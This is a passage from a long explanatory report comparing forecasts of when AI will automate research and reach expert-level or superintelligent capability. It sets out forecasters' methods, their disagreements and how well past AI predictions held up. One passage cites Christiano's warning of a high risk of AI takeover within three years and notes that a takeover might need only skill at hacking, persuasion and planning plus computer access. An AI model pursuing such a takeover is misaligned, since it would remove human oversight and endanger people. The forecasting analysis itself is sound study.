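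The group also tried keeping only futures that had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well as a 1.7-fold one in November, and this gave later dates. In the typical future that matched only the November figure, the speed-up was growing even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, so the February 2027 date depends partly on faster growth than the group thinks took place.

### Simpler extrapolations

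Lifland and colleagues checked the model against several trends that they could extend without simulating a company:

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | The full feedback loop, matched to 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | AI's taste, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | How much each point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
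| Automation levels | How much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | How much faster Anthropic's staff feel they work | Mid-2028 |

Readers can redo a version of the taste calculation by hand. In August the forecasters thought AI's taste improved by 2.3 to 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If AI had reached the median researcher's taste by September 2026, as in the filtered model's middle case, and needed 3 more standard deviations to become a SAR, it would take six to eight months at twice the 2025 pace. The SAR would then arrive between March and May 2027. Each standard deviation below that starting point adds two to three months. The group's own extrapolation usually starts lower, which is one reason its dates are later than the filtered model's.

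Nobody knows the right starting point, because models are much better at designing experiments than at choosing between research proposals. Someone who thinks experiment design is what companies lack will find a SAR in 2027 easy to believe. But a SAR also has to set the direction of the research, and there is little evidence that models' research taste matches a median researcher's.

The method that uses ECI points treats each point as multiplying the speed of research. Ten points at 1.05 each multiply it by 1.6, and ten at 1.10 each multiply it by 2.6. The group concludes that this multiplier has been rising and extends the rise in a straight line. Taking the staff's reports of their own speed at face value gives December 2027. Assuming that AI provided no meaningful help a year ago gives July, because the rise to the present level must then have been steeper.

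In Anthropic's records of automation levels, Claude did none of the research fully autonomously, and a SAR would have to do nearly all of it that way. Any extrapolation from these records to a SAR therefore has to assume that full autonomy will increase as the lower levels of automation have. That is a large assumption, since the tasks people still do themselves are probably the hardest to hand over.

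Davidson's toy model also implies a SAR in 2027, if software alone can sustain an explosion. All the straight extrapolations leave out further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also be too early if the recent pace came partly from gains that companies can't repeat.

### Five methods, one company

The five methods share most of their data, so their agreement to within about a year and a half is weaker evidence than it looks. The speed-up of 1.7, the staff's reports and the automation levels all describe Anthropic in 2026. If Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, as METR thought possible, then Anthropic's index overstates the recent pace, and the filtered model, the taste extrapolation and the method that uses ECI points would give dates that are too early. If employees overestimate their own speed, that would distort at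 least two of the methods.

Little of the evidence is measurement that outsiders can check. The public curve shows that the gain in Anthropic's index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. 凤凰网 reports that the group itself points out that there is much less public evidence for the 80% that METR credited to AI, and therefore for the 1.7 figure. The forecasters estimated the slope of research taste, the value of the best researcher's taste and the uplift of an Automated Coder, and based some of these estimates on a test or a survey.

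The people aren't independent of one another either. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling behind her estimate of Anthropic's labour uplift, and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Kokotajlo used Greenblatt's private estimate of uplift, and Tadepalli used Greenblatt's formula to criticise the result. Counting their views as four or five independent opinions would be a mistake, although they disagree publicly and may well be right.

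### From SAR to TED-AI

The extrapolations in the table all stop at a SAR, so the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on the full model and on the authors' judgement. The company would have more than ten months to turn a SAR into TED-AI before 2028 if the SAR arrived in February 2027, but only weeks if it arrived that December.

The forecasters have adjusted the model's gap between an Automated Coder and TED-AI by hand, both lengthening and shortening it. In August Halstead gave a 25% chance that hidden delays would make the gap at least six months, and in some simulations also capped it at two, five or ten years because AI might speed up chip production. Lifland shortened the gap for a similar reason. These corrections are sensible, but nobody has data on how long this step takes.

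A 35–65% chance before 2028 implies at least as high a chance by the end of 2028. But TED-AI falls well short of superintelligence.

### What do other forecasters expect?

Other forecasts are hard to compare with these because people use the same words for different things. Mowshowitz sees a "substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027, but counts a SAR as a form of it, and puts the chance of a SAR that year at a little under 50%. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had anything close to a SAR by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

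Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gives dates for an AI takeover. According to Mowshowitz, he expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Forbes Australia quoted Christiano telling an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". To take over, an AI might need only great skill at hacking, persuasion and planning, and enough access to computers. It wouldn't have to be better than the best people at film editing or tax law, so a high risk of takeover by 2029 can't be read as a probability of superintelligence by 2028.

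Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). "Superhuman AI" could mean anything from a SAR to superintelligence, so it is unclear whether the new date supports the claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2028.

Company leaders see models that outsiders don't, but they also need investors to expect great things. In 2025 Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as roughly a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and argues that it would be misleading for the company to mean something much weaker. This standard is at least as demanding as TED-AI, and the deadline is only months away. In August Claude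 still needed human supervision in all of Anthropic's own research, so the prediction looks likely to fail, though perhaps by less than most people would have guessed in 2025.

Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years (by about 2030). These predictions are compatible with superintelligence in 2028 but don't imply it.

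Surveys of researchers are more representative, but they go out of date quickly. The median answer of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task comes from 2023, before companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so it is poor evidence of what the same researchers would answer now. Asking precise questions about AI progress is also hard. For a pilot study of forecasters, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined progress as growth in effective compute. METR notes that this definition requires deciding when two models made with different methods perform equally well, which becomes difficult when one is far more capable than the other.

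Forecasting platforms collect predictions from many people and update them daily, but their best-known AI questions set a low bar. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks a question about "weakly general AI" from the platform Metaculus. A single system can meet that standard by passing a handful of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, so the platform's date for it is not a date for superintelligence.

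| Who | Milestone | Date or probability | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | A little under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Tadepalli | TED-AI | Unlikely before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | November 2026 |
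| Christiano | AI takeover | High risk within three years | November 2026 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Musk | AI that surpasses people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) | September 2026 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | February 2026 |
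| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | 2025 |
| AI academics | Machines that beat people at every task | 2047 (median) | 2023 |

Only Musk and Patel, and perhaps Sentinel and Anthropic, give dates for something like superintelligence. Of these forecasts, only Musk's both falls clearly within the 2028 deadline and is likely to still be unresolved in a few months. The other early dates are for steps toward superintelligence.

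### Why do informed people disagree?

Most of these forecasters have read the same METR report. They disagree mainly about which step in the argument for 2028 will fail or take years.

Yann LeCun rejects the first step of the argument. He considers large language models a dead end, in which case better scores on coding and mathematics won't lead to a SAR. That view has been harder to believe since models began proving famous theorems. But people who accept that AI can do research tasks still disagree about how well, partly because they look at different tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks, and considers a gap of more than 100 times plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a third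 to a half as long as on METR's. Someone who gives a model easily checked software tasks could therefore see a time horizon 40 to 60 times as long as someone who gives the same model randomly chosen company tasks.

Tadepalli accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI's help with labour explains most of it. Someone who replaces 1.7 with about 1.4 has no reason to keep the scenarios in which a SAR arrives in February 2027. Tadepalli also calls people's reactions to the evidence "suspiciously asymmetric". That worry is fair, because so many forecasters moved in the same direction in one month, but they would also have done so if METR's report was very good evidence.

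People also disagree about whether AI's help compounds. Naam doubts it, Davidson thinks it could go either way, and Cotra's one-year extrapolation assumes it. They could agree about everything that has happened so far and still give dates many years apart. Mowshowitz points out that when people extrapolate an exponential, small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

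Forecasters disagree most about how soon a SAR would lead to TED-AI. Mowshowitz expects this to happen quickly because a SAR can build better AI. Tadepalli thinks a SAR may have to wait for data from other fields, and argues that METR's report gives people who already expected such a delay no reason to change their minds. If two forecasters expected a SAR in July 2027, but one thought the step to TED-AI would take six months and the other three years, their dates for TED-AI would be January 2028 and July 2030.

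Patel accepts the step that Tadepalli questions. His later date of 2030 reflects doubt about when AI will automate research, rather than a compromise. A slow year of progress in AI research would therefore push his date back, but it would have much less effect on the forecast of someone who expects the delay to come from hospitals and courts.

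## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

People have been predicting when machines would reach human level since the field began, and the early predictions were badly wrong. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Shortly before that, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took until 1997. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

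Today's forecasters have plenty of measurements to extend, while Simon had none. But a measured trend, such as the growth of time horizons, describes only the past. A forecast of superintelligence also claims that the trend will continue and that some point on it amounts to superintelligence. Forecasters can check the first claim every few months, but they can't check the second until someone builds a superintelligence.

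### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Several came from LEAP, a panel on which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish about AI progress than most members.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
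|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
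| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd blames many of his own misses on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued.

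Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, 28 years before that date, though with a mathematician guiding the work. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

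Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an older contest. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and AI specialists 24.6%, to four AI results that later happened, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they actually did, and climate specialists expected 60 times as much.

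People who follow AI closely forecast benchmark results well, which qualifies Todd's conclusion that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow. Epoch AI helped grade forecasts of AI progress in 2025 by 421 people, recruited mostly through an AI newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research, but too low on cybersecurity and computer use, and slightly too high on SWE-bench. They were hardly typical, since half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Yet even they underestimated revenue, expecting the leading AI companies to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

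### Were company leaders too optimistic?

Company leaders were the only group in Todd's comparison that mostly overestimated AI progress, and they did so only slightly. Reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

Dario Amodei's best-known prediction fits that rule. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions, marks this one as missed. But in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). The prediction therefore came true at Anthropic about four to seven months late, and took longer elsewhere.

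Broader predictions have done worse. Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September had come true. However, it selects highly publicized predictions, which are probably less accurate than most. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is still open, and Redwood Research expected it to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. Redwood's more modest forecast, that AI would by then make research engineering inside AI companies about twice as fast, looks about right or slightly low.

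In his latest forecast, made in September, Musk predicted that AI would surpass people in every field in about 15 months. Todd's rule multiplies that wait by one to three, which gives a date between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2030. But the rule is based on claims about code, products and revenue, and Musk's record on this question gives little reason to apply it so generously.

### A correction that went too far

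Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how hard it is to correct for having underestimated the pace of AI progress. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case growth had sped up. About three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

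In November METR measured 27 hours. At the current rate of growth, that would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within Cotra's January range and about a third of the March guess. The comparison isn't exact because METR had switched to harder tasks, but the January forecast has been more accurate so far than the March correction. Cotra had also cited agents that had written whole programs, such as a web browser, but those programs were unusually well specified, and agents can work for much longer on software like that.

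Cotra, who made this mistake, came third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey. A single surprising result can lead even a very good forecaster to overadjust, and METR's study of Anthropic, which changed so many people's views in November, is also largely a single result.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in more detail than any other group. Kokotajlo owes part of his reputation to a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, followed by agents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the essay as reading like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

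Forecast dates for superhuman AI have been less stable. The table shows the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI). The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
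|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | | METR's study of Anthropic |

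Newspapers reported the first change as a retreat from a firm prediction of 2027. They compared the group's old most likely year with its new median, but the median is nearly always later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. They also attributed results to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own median moved later by about two and a half years.

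That move had several causes. Kokotajlo thought progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland added two years in July 2025 after the group corrected its forecasting model and METR found that AI was slowing programmers down. He added another two in November, when he saw early results from the group's replacement model, which it published in December.

By their update of 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had new measurements from METR and thought horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Their forecasts for an Automated Coder became about a year and a half earlier, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. Part of this change came from Kokotajlo's judgement that an Automated Coder would need a shorter horizon than he had previously thought.

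The August update changed the group's methods more than its forecast dates. In November, the group got what looked like direct evidence that AI was speeding up research much more than the group's model allowed.

The group has also graded *AI 2027* against actual events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. The scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, the same events would take 44 months and end in December 2028. At 70% they would end in March 2029, and at 90% in spring 2028.

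An average like that can hide large errors. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Its error on practical work was much larger. Naam calculates that the tasks it expected AI to complete with 80% reliability were 111 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own staff's use of AI, and 114 times as long as Google's.

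### Honest updating or a weak method?

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, published its reasons and corrected its errors in public. This is a reason to trust it more than a group that never moved its dates, because new evidence should change a forecast. It spent most of 2025 pushing its dates back, which a group that simply wanted early dates would probably not have done.

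The way forecasts have changed also suggests a weak method. Forecasters who have taken all the available evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. Five consecutive moves in the same direction suggest that he was adjusting too slowly. He says that in 2021 he discounted early dates because people drawn to AI tend to believe in them. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November, arguing that many people should have made their latest revisions months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own speed-up.

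Since April 2025 the problem has looked more like overreaction. If *p* is the probability someone gives to an event, *p*(1 − *p*) measures their uncertainty, which is highest at 50% and zero when they are certain. For someone who weighs evidence correctly, the squared changes in *p* should on average add up to the fall in this uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster goes from 40% to 15% and then to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.25² + 0.35², or about 0.19, but the uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. One such swing can be bad luck, since early evidence is sometimes misleading, but repeated swings would mean the forecaster reacts too strongly to each new result. Kokotajlo's medians similarly moved one way and then back within 19 months.

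Some of the movement also came from changes to the forecasting method, which are better evidence of errors in the earlier dates than of changes in AI progress. In August the group thought that AI's effect on the speed of research was further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than almost anything else it tracked. In November it calculated that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. AI probably didn't make up that much ground in three months, so the change in method is a more likely explanation, and at least one of the estimates was probably badly wrong.

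The November estimate could be the wrong one. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-off boost a year later, in which case AI's help with research would explain less of its speed-up. However, METR's staff saw internal evidence that outsiders haven't, and they credited AI with most of the recent acceleration. The public scores fit both explanations, but only AI's help with research would give a reason to expect further acceleration.

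The group seems to update its forecasts honestly, but its method can't yet distinguish 2028 from 2030. Between January and November 2026, Kokotajlo's central dates moved forward by about two to three years and Lifland's by more than four, while only about two years remain before the end of 2028.

### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over?

There is little sign so far that people who are right about the next year are also right about the next decade, which limits how useful a forecaster's record is here. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no significant correlation with people's views of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at everything by 2030 did about as well on the yearly questions as people who expected it later. Forecasters who agree on next year's FrontierMath score can still disagree on whether a perfect score would bring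 superintelligence any closer.

Eighteen months of results also provide less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because the forecasting errors were related. Mathematics scores, coding scores, time horizons and revenue all rose faster than expected during the same surge, so a forecaster who doubted that it would last got nearly all of them wrong, which is closer to making one mistake than several. If the surge had faded in mid-2025, the same cautious forecasts would have looked accurate.

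The questions also leave out most of what could cause a delay. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters earned their reputations by extending technical trends, and have done much worse on politics, economics and culture. *AI 2027*, for example, forecast that China would nationalise much of its AI research by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. A financial crash or a law that slows development could decide whether a forecast of late 2028 comes true, and forecasters have no comparable record of predicting such events.

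Past underestimates are still a good reason to raise a very low probability. Suppose someone in early 2025 gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and thinks the progress since then was three times as likely if it does arrive by that date as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability should now be about 14%. It would reach 50% only if the progress were 19 times as likely. Benchmark scores are unlikely to be such strong evidence, because they would probably also have risen quickly if AI were going to master checkable tasks and then spend years stuck on the rest.
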